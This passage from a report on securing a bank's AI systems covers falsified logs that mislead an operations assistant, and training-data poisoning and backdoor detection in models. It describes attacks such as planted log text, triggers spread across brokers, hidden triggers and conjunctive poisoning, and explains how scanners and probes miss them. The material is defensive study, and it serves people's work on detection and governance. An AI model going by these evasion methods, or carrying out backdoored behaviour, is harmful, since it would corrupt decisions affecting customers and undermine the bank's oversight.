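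Here φ_m, φ_t and φ_l are the figures from the metrics, traces and logs, d measures how far they disagree, and δ is the largest disagreement the bank accepts. The bank has to set δ in advance, using data it knows is clean. It can calculate d by dividing the largest gap between any two of the three figures by the usual size of such a gap.

Suppose customers make 10,000 payments in a minute and 200 of them fail. The bank traces one payment in ten. The usual gap between the figures is 0.5 percentage points, and δ is 4.

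| Situation | Metrics | Traces | Logs | d | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal minute | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 0.2 | Consistent |
| A stranger causes 1,600 false error lines | 2.0% | 2.1% | 18.0% | 32 | Inconsistent |
| The collector loses half of the successful payments | 3.9% | 4.1% | 3.9% | 0.4 | Consistent |

In the second case, the stranger requests payment pages that don't exist. The website logs each request as a failed payment, although nothing reaches the gateway. The largest gap is 16 points, 32 times the usual gap, so the test fails.

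Traces and log lines often share a request number, which a program can use to match them, as *UniSage* (2025) does. If all 1,800 error lines came from real payments, about 180 of them would have a trace, but only about 20 do. The bank can then find out which source is wrong.

In the third case, all three figures are nearly twice the true rate, but the test still passes. The figures agree because they all went through the same faulty collector. Bilal and colleagues warn that correlated sensors may agree and still be wrong. They recommend using a failed test as a reason to seek confirmation or give the agent less freedom, but they don't treat a pass as proof. They report no trial of the test, so its false positive rate is unknown.

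The test probably wouldn't have stopped Pasquini and colleagues' attack either. Their faulty requests caused real errors, which would also have shown up in the metrics and traces. Only the explanation for those errors was false, and comparing error rates wouldn't have checked it.

### Checking what arrived and who sent it

The bank can catch the faulty collector by comparing what its servers sent with what the collector received, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recommend in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*. Each payment server counts its own events and reports the total by a separate route. In the third case, the servers would report 10,000 payments and the collector would report 5,100.

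If the collector has more events than the servers report sending, somebody else may be sending events in a server's name, or a server may have sent some twice after losing its connection. An intruder who controls a server can falsify its count as well as its events, so the card network's total is a better comparison when the bank can get it.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest checking whether one source dominates a statistic, for example by supplying 90% of the bad results for a tool. Suppose the assistant chooses repairs by their past success rate. In its records, restarting the gateway failed in 50 of 200 attempts, or 25%. But one test server reported 45 of those failures, in 46 attempts. Without that server, the failure rate is 5 in 154, or about 3%.

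A program can do this for every statistic by leaving out one source at a time and recalculating. It can't tell whether the source is falsifying data, malfunctioning or in an unusual situation, so a person has to investigate. The check will miss an attacker who spreads false reports across many sources. The bank should also log every change to the definition of success, because anyone who can make an error code count as a success can reverse the statistic without altering any logged event.

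### Why tamper-evident storage can't fix a false log

The bank can keep its system logs in the same kind of append-only storage as the hashes of its credit files, which makes it hard for an intruder to erase evidence of a break-in unnoticed. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) describes such a system, in which each server signs its records in linked batches. In a test, the system detected all 500 alterations made to the stored records.

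Their system also reports whether the records for a given period are complete. Without this information, an assistant can't distinguish an hour without errors from an hour whose error lines are missing. The bank already sends the latest hash from its credit data log to its auditor each evening. It should send the latest hash from its system logs every few minutes, because an intruder could delete the newest batches before the bank sends the next hash, and the shorter chain would still be valid.

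None of this helps if a log line was false when the server wrote it. If a stranger types a false explanation into the username field, the server accurately logs the text, signs it and preserves it. According to He and Yu, valid signatures show that nobody altered the accepted records, but cannot prove that an event happened in the application. They also assume that no intruder controls the server or its key.

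They store outsiders' text apart from the main record, which holds only a reference to it. No planted text succeeded in 50 trials of each version of the system, though the true success rate for each could still be as high as about 7%.

When the bank finds a false line in the log, it should mark that line as it would any other false record. The program that feeds the assistant then has to leave the line out.

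### Actions that should wait

Some false log lines will get through, so the bank also has to limit what the assistant can do because of them. Reading more logs is harmless, but the three repairs in Pasquini and colleagues' experiment would all have weakened security. A reasonable set of rules for the example bank would be:

| Action | What has to happen first |
|---|---|
| Read more logs or run a test payment | Nothing |
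| Restart one of several gateways | A test payment through that gateway fails |
| Restart the last working gateway | A test payment fails and an engineer approves |
| Install software, change its version or add a source for it | The version and source are on the bank's approved list, and an engineer approves |
| Change a security setting | An engineer approves |
| Close a security alert or recommend no action | An engineer reads the original log entries |

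The test payment is a useful second source because its result doesn't come from the logs. A second log line from the same server would add little evidence, and another model's summary of the same logs would add none.

The assistant must not be able to skip these rules, so Bilal and colleagues propose a separate program that allows a change only if the bank's policy permits it, the system would still meet its basic requirements afterwards, and the evidence passes the checks on origin and consistency. An assistant that accepts a false explanation can still propose the wrong repair, but it can't carry it out on its own. The protection depends on how well the rules are written, since a rule that allows any restart will also allow a pointless one.

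Engineers make mistakes as well, especially when they are tired or get many requests with little detail. The approval screen should therefore show the log fields the diagnosis relies on and who wrote each one. If the only support for installing an older version is text from a website visitor, the engineer should be able to see that at once.

Waiting also costs money when the fault is real. If slow payments cost the bank £200 a minute and an engineer takes ten minutes to answer, the delay costs £2,000. That is worth spending to check a software change that could let an intruder in, but not to check a restart of one gateway out of four, which takes two minutes and does little harm if the assistant is wrong. The failed test payment is enough evidence for the restart.

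## Testing training data and trained models for hidden corruption

False log lines can also reach the operations assistant's training data through the incident files. The example bank can hold a training set for days while testing it, which it can't do with a live price. The bank should run the tests that need few resources on everything, and run the more resource-intensive ones only on data and models that have passed.

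| Test, cheapest first | What it needs | What it finds best |
|---|---|---|
| Schema and range checks | A list of permitted values | Conversion errors |
| Duplicate search | The records | Records loaded twice; poison copied from a template |
| Comparison between batches | Earlier batches | Faults that affect many records |
| Label audit | People, or a second record of the outcome | Wrong labels |
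| Outliers in a model's internal representations | A model trained on the data | Records that reach their label for an unusual reason |
| Tracing a bad output | A known bad output and repeated training | The source of a failure that somebody has noticed |
| Backdoor scan | The finished model and specialised software | Backdoors like those the scanner's developers tested |

### The cheap tests

A schema lists a dataset's fields, with the type and permitted values of each. The example bank checks each field separately, so it accepts a record of a 19-year-old with a 25-year-old mortgage. The bank should add rules that compare fields, such as one requiring that an account be no older than its holder. A program can apply dozens of these rules to 10 million records in minutes, but plausible records written by an attacker will pass them all.

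Comparing hashes finds exact duplicates. To find near-duplicates, a program can ignore names and dates, or count how many runs of five words two texts share. Poisoned records often have something in common, because a model learns a trigger by seeing it repeatedly with the same outcome. The bank can look for such patterns by counting outcomes for every value of every field. Suppose 3% of borrowers default, but none of the 300 with a particular employer code did. The chance of this in clean data is about 1 in 9,300, so a bank with 10,000 codes of that size should expect about one such code without any attack, which is few enough to investigate easily.

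Checking text for odd phrases is less reliable. *SCOUT* (2025) describes three attacks on healthcare models in which the triggers are ordinary medical terms, so filters that look for unnatural language miss them. The defence it proposes measures how strongly each word pushes a model towards a particular answer.

To compare batches, lenders often use the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (a_i − e_i) × ln(a_i / e_i)

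To calculate the population stability index, a program divides a field such as income into bands and compares each band's share of the old batch with its share of the new one. By convention, a value above 0.1 is worth checking and one above 0.25 is a large shift. If a program reads pence as pounds, nearly every income lands in the top band and the index rises far above both thresholds. But if someone adds 250 poisoned records to one of ten equal bands in a batch of a million, the index is only about 0.0000006.

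In a label audit, someone checks whether the recorded outcomes are right. For its own loans, the example bank can compare every "repaid" label with its payment ledger. For headlines, people have to relabel a random sample. If a share p of the labels is wrong, the sample needs about 3/p records for a 95% chance of including at least one wrong label. That is 3,000 records if 0.1% are wrong, but 120,000 if 250 in 10 million are. A more efficient approach is to train a model on nine tenths of the data, run it on the remaining tenth, and have people check the labels that differ most from its predictions. Neither method detects poisoned records whose labels are correct.

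### Spectral signatures

A neural network processes each record in layers, and each layer turns the record into a list of numbers called an internal representation. If the network gives two records the same label for different reasons, their representations may differ even if the records look alike.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this to find poisoned images:

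1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training record through it and save the representation from one of the later layers.
3. For each label, calculate the average representation and subtract it from that of each record.
4. Find the direction in which the results vary most.
5. Score each record by the square of its distance from the average in that direction.
6. Remove the records with the highest scores, then retrain from scratch. The number to remove is 1.5 times the most that an attacker is likely to have poisoned.

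The method works if there are enough poisoned records, and they are far enough from the rest, to determine the direction in step 4. If they make up a share ε of the records with one label, and their average is a distance Δ from the average of the sound records, they add ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between the two averages.

Suppose 250 of 5,000 records are poisoned, the variance of the sound records is 1 in every direction, and Δ is 12. The poison adds 6.8 to the variance in its direction, which makes that direction easy to find. A typical poisoned record scores about 130, while almost all sound records score below 13. The bank removes 375 records, made up of all 250 poisoned ones and 125 sound ones.

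If the same 250 records are among 10 million that share a label, they add only 0.0036 to the variance. Some harmless difference, such as that between mortgages and credit cards, will almost certainly add more, so the program will score the records along the wrong direction.

Tran and colleagues proved that the method can separate the two groups if

Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. At a 5% share, Δ has to be about 11σ. With 250 records in 10 million, it has to be about 490σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can also succeed at shorter distances.

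The tests of the method used CIFAR-10, a set of small images with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. With 250 poisoned images, the network misclassified about 90% of test images that contained the trigger. After one round of removal and retraining, that rate was usually within one percentage point of a clean network's. The method failed when applied to the images themselves instead of the representations.

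### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) saved the output of the network's last hidden layer for every training record. They grouped the records by label and reduced each output to a few numbers. They then used k-means, a standard clustering method, to divide each label's records into two clusters.

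K-means always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the defender has to judge whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues suggest three ways:

- Compare sizes. Clean data tended to split roughly in half, while poison formed a smaller cluster.
- Calculate the silhouette score, which measures how well the clusters are separated. They considered a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 reasonable.
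- Retrain without one cluster and see how the new model classifies it. If it mostly assigns a different label, the cluster is probably poisoned.

The method in "Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering" put poisoned and clean records in different clusters more than 99% of the time in tests on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. It needs no trusted dataset, which is useful to a bank that doesn't know which of its data is clean.

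### When poisoned records don't stand apart

These methods find a corrupted record only if the network represents it differently from other records with the same label, and an attacker can prevent this. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned images had representations close to those of sound images. The researchers ran the spectral method on sets of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and gave it an advantage by specifying the label to examine. In most sets, none of the 135 images it flagged was poisoned. In its best set, it found almost half of the poisoned images.

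Clean data can also look suspicious. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examined natural backdoors, patterns that can control a model's answer although nobody planted them. The silhouette scores of clean sets overlapped with those of sets that contained the patterns, and many clean sets scored highest. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), clustering is also poor at detecting subtle triggers, such as a single changed pixel.

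*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applied the 2018 spectral method to models that read program code. Poisoning 1% of the training examples was enough for every attack on these models to succeed every time. That 1% is 400 times the share in the example of 250 records among 10 million.

Methods that work on images may not work on a bank's tables. Logistic regression has no hidden layers, so the bank would have to apply these methods to the inputs or train a separate network. With decision trees, it could use the list of branches each applicant ends up in as the representation. In either case, the bank should measure performance on its own data by adding a few hundred marked false records to a copy and counting how many the method finds.

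### Finding 250 poisoned records among 10 million

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms when poisoned records are rare. Suppose it catches 99% of poisoned records and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. With 250 poisoned records among 10 million, it flags about 248 poisoned records and 99,998 sound ones, so about one flag in 400 is correct. At two minutes per flag, a person would need more than 3,300 hours to check them all.

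Provenance makes the flags much more useful. Suppose the records came through 2,000 loan brokers, with 5,000 records each. In clean data, the detector would flag about 50 records per broker, with a standard deviation of about 7. If all the poison came through one broker, that broker would have about 295 flagged records, far outside the normal range, and about 248 of them (84%) would be poisoned.

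The advantage shrinks as the attacker spreads the poison:

| Brokers used | Poisoned records per broker | Average flags per affected broker | Result if the alarm is set at 75 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 295 | Finds the broker |
| 10 | 25 | 74.5 | Finds about half of them, plus about one innocent broker |
| 250 | 1 | 51 | Finds almost none |

The calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, but a broker that serves mostly students may get many flags because its customers are unusual. The bank should therefore compare each broker with its past record and with similar brokers. It should also group the flags by delivery, program version, uploading account and labeler, because an attacker who used many brokers may have used only one account.

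### Tracing a bad output to training records

Once somebody has noticed a bad output, the bank can look for the records that caused it. With a small credit model, it can remove one broker's records at a time, retrain, and see whether the output changes. At one minute per run, testing 2,000 brokers takes about 33 hours. But if the attacker put enough poisoned data in each of two brokers' records to create the backdoor, removing either broker's records alone will leave it in place.

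Larger models take too long to retrain this often. Influence functions instead estimate how the output would change without a given record, based on how the model's loss on that record and the output each depend on the model's parameters. Tran and colleagues point out that this method doesn't directly apply to backdoors, because a backdoored model gets ordinary test examples right, so the defender has no error to trace. The bank first needs an example that contains the trigger, such as an approval nobody can explain.

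### Certified defence by partition

With a certified defence, the bank can prove that an attack below a certain size could not have changed a particular answer. One such method divides the training data among many models and uses their most common answer.

A program hashes each record and uses the hash to assign the record to one of 1,000 groups. The bank trains a separate model on each group. When a customer applies, every model votes to approve, refuse or refer the application to a person, and the bank takes the option with the most votes.

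Suppose 700 models vote to approve, 250 to refuse and 50 to refer. If an attacker inserts or removes one training record, only one group changes, so at most one model changes its vote. The worst case is a switch from approve to refuse, which reduces the lead by two. After r insertions or removals, there are at least 700 − r votes to approve and at most 250 + r to refuse. Approval is therefore certain to win if

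700 − r > 250 + r

which means r < 225. With 225 changes, the vote could be tied at 475. In general, r has to be less than half the winner's lead over the runner-up. Editing a record counts as one removal and one insertion, because the edited record may go to a different group, so the answer is safe against up to 112 edits.

The proof holds only if the models share nothing that depends on the training data. If a program fills in missing incomes with the overall average before dividing the records, one false income could affect all 1,000 models. The program also has to assign each record to a group by its contents instead of its row number, because an inserted row would change the number of every row after it.

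Each model is trained on only a thousandth of the data. With 10 million records and a 3% default rate, that is 10,000 records and about 300 defaults. This may be enough for a simple credit model but not for learning about rare kinds of borrower. To estimate the loss in accuracy without training all the models, the bank can train 20 of them and compare their combined vote with the results of its normal model.

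Total training time may change little, since each model trains on so little data. However, every decision requires running 1,000 models, which is feasible for a credit application but impractical for a large language model. With 100 models and a vote of 70 to 25, each decision would take a tenth as much computation, but the guarantee would cover only 22 insertions or removals.

The guarantee also varies between applicants. A vote of 480 to 470 is safe against only four changes, and an attacker is most likely to target such close cases. The proof does not show that the answer is correct, because all the models could have learned the same mistake from sound data.

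The bank could also assign records by broker instead of individually. With the same vote, the answer would then stay the same as long as fewer than 225 brokers were corrupt, no matter how many false records each supplied. This doesn't work for the credit bureau, because it supplies part of every record.

### Scanning a finished model

A purchased model can have a backdoor and still do well on ordinary tests, as Hu and colleagues' poisoned models did. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small language model trained to accept a user's wrong answer whenever the question began with a certain short phrase. Without the phrase, the model answered about 88% of questions correctly, as it had before that training, so a tester could have found the backdoor only by guessing the phrase.

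Backdoor scanners therefore look for other evidence. Weight analysis searches the model's parameters for statistical patterns common in backdoored models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that consistently makes the model misbehave.

### The TrojAI programme

The largest public test of such scanners was TrojAI, which the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, announced in 2019. Test teams trained many secret models, and research groups submitted programs to identify the ones with backdoors. In many rounds, about half the models had them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes the results. The programme concentrated on finished models and did not cover finding poisoned records in datasets.

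Most results use ROC-AUC, the chance that a scanner scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when the teams had similar models for comparison, but it was much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion took more computing and was arguably the most successful approach. The inversion method PICCOLO scored about 0.9 on 3,839 language-processing models. In a round on programs that detect malicious PDF files, a method that measured the importance of each input scored up to 0.99. Such programs often work from a table of file properties, so this result may be the most relevant to credit models.

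Trigger inversion is harder with large language models because there are so many possible trigger phrases and the response they produce is unknown. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that searching for the trigger and the response together tends not to converge.

BAIT, the winner of TrojAI's language-model rounds, searches only for the hidden response. It adds one possible first word (or part of a word) of that response to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues the same way each time. It repeats this for the whole vocabulary. If the model keeps completing the same sentence, it probably learned that sentence from poisoned data. BAIT's average score was 0.98 on a set of 125 models, compared with 0.61 for older methods, and it scored a perfect 1.0 in the competition.

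This test favoured BAIT because the planted responses were fixed sentences. A backdoor that made the example bank's assistant recommend the wrong repair in different words each time would be harder to find.

### What failed to carry over

The scanners often did worse on models unlike those their developers had used. Reese and colleagues ran the scanners from each of three image-classifier rounds on the models from the other two. One team's scanner did well on the December 2020 models it was built for, but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Another did well on the February 2021 models but poorly on both earlier sets. A third team's scanners generalized better with each round.

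Scanners built for image models often failed on language models, and adapting them took substantial work. Scanners were also sensitive to how long and how fast a model had been trained, which a bank rarely knows about a model it has purchased.

Some scanners were also less reliable on weak backdoors. Backdoored models in the language-model round had to respond to their triggers more than 95% of the time, and the four best scanners all scored 1.0 on those models. On 12 models whose backdoors worked less often, the same scanners' results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In a round on question-answering models, however, weaker backdoors reduced the typical score by less than 0.05. *EntropyScan* (2026), a scanner for models that read images and text, worked best on backdoors with a high success rate.

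A weak backdoor can still be useful to an attacker. If a credit model approved only one in three applications that contained the trigger, a fraudster could apply three times.

Natural backdoors caused false alarms throughout the programme. Removing a backdoor completely is still an unsolved problem, and a repaired model may still contain part of it. Reese and colleagues list models with more than seven billion parameters, reasoning models and agents among the areas that need further work, and the example bank's assistant may well fall into all three categories.

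### Newer work on language models

More recent scanners try to find the trigger itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes results for a Microsoft scanner that gets a model to reproduce training examples it has memorized. The scanner looks for phrases that recur in those examples and ranks them by their effect on the model's output and internal attention. It requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the response.

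The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with backdoors that trigger a fixed response, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It also recovered a working trigger from most of the six models with a backdoor that produced insecure code. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that the false positive rate is low. It could still be about 20%, and at that rate a bank that scanned 200 clean models would get about 40 false alarms. To use the scanner, a bank also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which it won't have if it only rents the model online.

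Other methods monitor a model while it runs. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal representation and estimates whether a backdoor is active. In Reese and colleagues' tests, the best probe for each backdoor averaged an ROC-AUC of 0.935. The average was 0.998 when the model had learned to give the planted response right after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later. These probes were trained on examples containing the trigger, which the bank wouldn't have. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes that scored above 0.99 without such examples, but only on models that researchers had backdoored for the purpose.

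A probe can also miss a backdoor because it is trained to detect the wrong thing. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied an eight-billion-parameter model with a harmless backdoor that makes it switch from English to French after a Latin phrase. Probes for language still classified the text as English through the middle and much of the later part of the network, although the model was about to write French. The backdoor's signal was in a part of the representation that the probes didn't use.

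If the bank can't rule out a backdoor, it could try to weaken any that exists without finding it first. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared six ways of doing this on a seven-billion-parameter model. Against backdoors that made the model refuse ordinary requests, the best method, CleanGen, cut the backdoors' average success rate from 84% to 0.09%. Against backdoors that made the model answer harmful requests, CleanGen left the rate at 42%, and the other five methods left it between 83% and 86%.

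Those five defences may have had no effect. The comparison gives 96% as the rate without any defence, but the figures behind that average are identical to those Li and colleagues report for a different kind of attack. Elsewhere they give the undefended rate for harmful requests as 84%, about the same as the rate with the five defences.

### Conjunctive poisoning

All these tests can fail if the corruption depends on a combination of sources and the bank tests each one separately. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) demonstrated this in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* with two files that accompany a language model: a wrapper program, which prepares the model's prompts and formats its answers, and a file containing the wrapper's settings. The wrapper changed the model's answers only when both files met certain conditions, and the model itself was unaltered.

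Researchers tested 15 models, using harmless changes such as an added banner. In the five models of the main test, the change got through in 91% to 100% of cases. It still got through in 68% to 82% of cases against defences that inspected one file at a time, filtered the text or verified only other parts of the system. Accuracy on most standard tasks stayed almost the same, so an ordinary acceptance test would probably not have detected the change. On a test of sentiment in film reviews, for example, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 90.8%.

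The attack requires a secret key on the running system, so an attacker would need some way to put one on the bank's machines. To block the attack, the bank should sign the model, wrapper and settings together and check the whole package. This works only if the versions the signer approved were clean.

Arif and colleagues studied software files, so their results apply to data sources only by analogy. But a similar combination can work in training data. Some of the backdoors in BAIT's tests had two triggers in different parts of the input and activated only when both were present.

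In the example bank's credit data, one trigger could be a loan purpose on the application form and the other an account type in the bureau's file. Each might appear in thousands of uncorrupted records with normal default rates, and only borrowers with both would have false "repaid" labels. Tests of either source alone would show nothing unusual, so the bank has to repeat its tests on the joined training table and count outcomes for pairs of values.

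The number of false alarms grows quickly as the bank tests larger combinations of values. With 40 fields of 20 values each, there are 312,000 pairs of values from different fields. If one in 10,000 looks suspicious by chance, someone has to investigate about 31 false alarms. At the same rate, combinations of three values produce about 7,900. The bank can reasonably test all pairs, but it should test larger combinations only if they could affect many decisions or large loans.

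### What a clean result justifies believing

How much a clean result should reassure the bank depends on how often the test misses a backdoor and how likely one was beforehand. If p is the probability before the test, d the share of backdoored models the test catches, and f its false positive rate, the probability after a clean result is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose the bank thinks there is a 2% chance that a purchased model has a backdoor. If the scanner catches 88% of backdoored models and never flags a clean one, as in the Microsoft results, a clean result lowers the probability to about 0.25%. If the scanner does no better than guessing on that kind of backdoor, it flags backdoored and clean models at the same rate, and the probability stays at 2%. An attacker who knows which scanner the bank uses will try to build a backdoor of that kind.

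As with price feeds, a second scanner adds little if it fails in the same cases as the first, which is likely if both look for fixed responses.

The bank should therefore write down what each test could have found. For training data, a useful entry might be: "We added 250 marked false records through one broker to a copy of table TT-12, and the test found that broker in 19 of 20 trials. On the original table it found nothing." This is good evidence that the original table contains no similar attack through one broker. It is almost no evidence about an attack that spreads 250 records over 250 brokers, and the bank should note that limit in the entry.

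## Assigning responsibility, auditing the checks and responding to a failure

The example bank's notes on what each test could have found are useful only if a named person with the authority to stop a model reads them. The bank relies on its suppliers' commitments for everything that happens before the data arrives.

### Who answers for what

| Party | Answers for | Evidence it should be able to produce |
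|---|---|---|
| Data vendor | Delivering what it collected, and telling customers about changes and errors | Signed batches; lists of the deliveries an error affected |
| Model supplier | The data it trained on and how it filtered that data | Descriptions of sources; results of its own tests |
| Data owner at the bank | Deciding whether a source is fit for a particular use, and blocking it if not | Inventory entry; provenance records |
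| Model validators | Showing what the bank's tests can and can't find | Detection rates for marked false records |
| Internal audit | Checking that the others did their work | Results of the audit described below |
| Supervisor | Judging the bank's arrangements, and problems that affect several firms | Examination findings |

The bank remains accountable for errors its suppliers cause. Singapore's new guidelines apply this principle to AI that third parties develop or operate, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026). A vendor may owe the bank compensation, but a customer who was wrongly refused will complain to the bank.

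Shared tables need particular care. The credit data team loads the bureau's files, and another team trains the overdraft model on a table built from them. If the meaning of a field changes, each team may assume the other has checked the change. To prevent this, the bank can require each model's owner to sign for every dataset the model uses.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) uses the term "effective challenge" for critical review by people with enough expertise, independence and standing to get changes made. Standing is the easiest of the three for banks to neglect, and a validator who can criticize a model but can't delay its release won't keep a poisoned model out of use. Under the same guidance, internal audit generally evaluates whether this work is rigorous rather than repeating it.

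### Contract terms that make checks possible

| Term | What to ask for | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | 30 days' notice of new software, layouts, sources or methods | Testing the new version before a model uses it |
| Signed deliveries | A signature and hash for every batch, in an agreed format | Detecting substituted or altered files |
| Disclosure of sources | The original producer of each dataset, and any subcontractors | Counting independent origins |
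| Notice of errors | Notice within 24 hours of confirming an error, with a list of affected deliveries | Searching the lineage records the same day |
| Corrections | Corrected records as new versions, with the old ones kept for as long as the law allows | Rebuilding a training set |
| Audit rights | Access to records and staff, and cooperation with tests | Checking that the vendor does what it certifies |
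| Freedom to warn | Permission to tell supervisors and other customers about errors | Limiting the damage at other firms |

The definition of a change should include code that the vendor considers routine, because a routine-looking server change caused Equifax's scoring error. However, a vendor that updates its software every day would send so many notices that nobody would read them. The bank could instead supply 1,000 artificial credit files with known correct results. The vendor would run them before and after each update and report only the differences, such as a change in an account's age.

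A mid-sized bank may lack the bargaining power to get audit rights from a large vendor. It can instead share the cost of one audit with other customers, or accept a report from an independent auditor. It should check the report's scope first, since many such reports cover computer security but not how the vendor collects and calculates its data.

### What a vendor can truthfully certify

The NSA guidance recommends that suppliers certify their data as containing no known compromised data. It also recommends that curators of public datasets be able to certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contained nothing malicious or inaccurate when they published it.

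The curators' certificate is much broader, and nobody who has assembled millions of records could honestly sign it without the words "to the best of their ability". With those words, curators promise to make an effort but don't guarantee the condition of the data. The guidance itself describes the filtering of training data as "a best-effort endeavor" and prescribing exact methods as impractical.

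The suppliers' certificate covers only the problems they know about, so the contract has to specify the checks behind it. A vendor could truthfully certify that it compared the dataset with a stated list of compromised sources on a stated date, and that people rechecked 3,000 randomly chosen labels and found no errors. From that sample, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the labels are wrong. In a dataset of 10 million records, nearly 10,000 labels could still be wrong, about 40 times the number of documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

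The NSA guidance also suggests that suppliers attest to their filtering methods and provide test results showing how well the methods work. This is more useful than a statement that the data is clean, because the buyer can judge the tests.

A false certificate may entitle the bank to compensation, but contracts often cap the amount at a year's fees. Under such a cap, if the bureau charges £40,000 a year and a corrupted batch causes the £72,000 of damage estimated earlier, the bank bears at least £32,000 itself.

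### What the rules require

Two of the main texts are laws. The others are standards and guidance, which usually create no legal duty themselves, though supervisors may consult them when judging a bank.

| Text | Force | In effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Law | Since 17 January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Law | For credit scoring, from 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
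| BCBS 239 | International standard, which national supervisors apply | Since 2016 for the largest banks |
| US model-risk guidance | Guidance | Since 17 April 2026 |
| US examiner framework for generative and agentic AI | Aid for examiners | Since 4 November 2026 |
| UK supervisory statement SS1/23 | Supervisor's expectations | Since 17 May 2024 |
| Singapore's AI risk guidelines | Guidance | From October 2027 and October 2028 |

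DORA comes closest to the list of contract terms above. It covers "digital and data services", so it can apply to a market data vendor as well as a cloud company. Contracts must cover the integrity and authenticity of data and help during an incident. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the financial firm rights of inspection and audit, and notice of developments that could seriously affect the service. But DORA doesn't require a supplier to show where each training record came from.

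Article 10 of the AI Act does address the origin of training data. A provider of a high-risk system has to manage how it collects, labels and cleans data, and the data has to be as free of errors as possible for its purpose. Article 15 requires protection against data poisoning, where appropriate. Scoring people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk, but detecting financial fraud does not. If the example bank used its own scoring model for customers in the EU, it would be the provider and have these duties. If it bought the model, most of them would fall on the supplier.

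Many banks have extended BCBS 239 from risk data to other data. Crisanto and colleagues report that in 2023, seven years after the deadline, only two of the 31 largest banks assessed fully complied with all its principles. Incomplete provenance and lineage records were among the obstacles. A bank that claims to follow BCBS 239 may still be unable to trace a bad batch of data.

In the United States, the new guidance replaced a 2011 letter, SR 11-7. The new guidance is mainly meant for banks with over $30 billion in assets, and supervisors can't criticize a bank just for not following it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. The guidance covers statistical models, such as one for credit scoring, but not rule-based software. The example bank's conversion program would therefore not count as a model, although it is the program most likely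 to read pence as pounds. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew the agency's 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models.

The April guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it would not apply to the trading agent or the operations assistant. In November, the OCC (2026) published a framework for examining such systems, which it calls "super intelligence". The OCC advises examiners to consider the consequences of a failure before the sophistication of the technology. A simple program that can make payments may be riskier than an advanced one that only drafts text.

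The OCC's framework sets no new requirements, but Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) says examiners may consider whether a bank can trace a system's outputs and whether the model came from outside. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) adds that banks should consider keeping enough records to reconstruct a system's significant actions, and having procedures to suspend it or reverse the harm. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that the framework mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. Examiners may already expect banks to have answers, however. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), which carries Reuters reporting from unnamed sources, describes US regulators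 asking whether banks can track and audit their agents' decisions.

The UK has no general AI law. SS1/23 sets out what the Prudential Regulation Authority expects of model risk management, including that a senior manager has overall responsibility. It applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, so it may not cover an ordinary mid-sized bank. Crisanto and colleagues also cite an industry forum, set up by the UK regulators, that gave firms non-binding advice to create data lineage templates.

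Singapore's guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all kinds of AI. Each institution needs an inventory that covers the training data and the people accountable for each system, and stricter controls for credit decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026). The requirements for oversight and risk management start on 7 October 2027, and those for life-cycle controls a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. If a bank can't reduce the risk of a supplier's AI to an acceptable level, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing that AI.

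Crisanto and colleagues compared the rules in China, the EU, Singapore, the UK and the US in March 2026, before the newest American and Singaporean texts appeared. They saw early agreement on privacy, data quality, security and governance. Several authorities also address data lineage in some form. The European Central Bank expects the data in banks' internal credit-risk models to be traceable, and China requires banks and insurers to verify the authenticity of data they buy.

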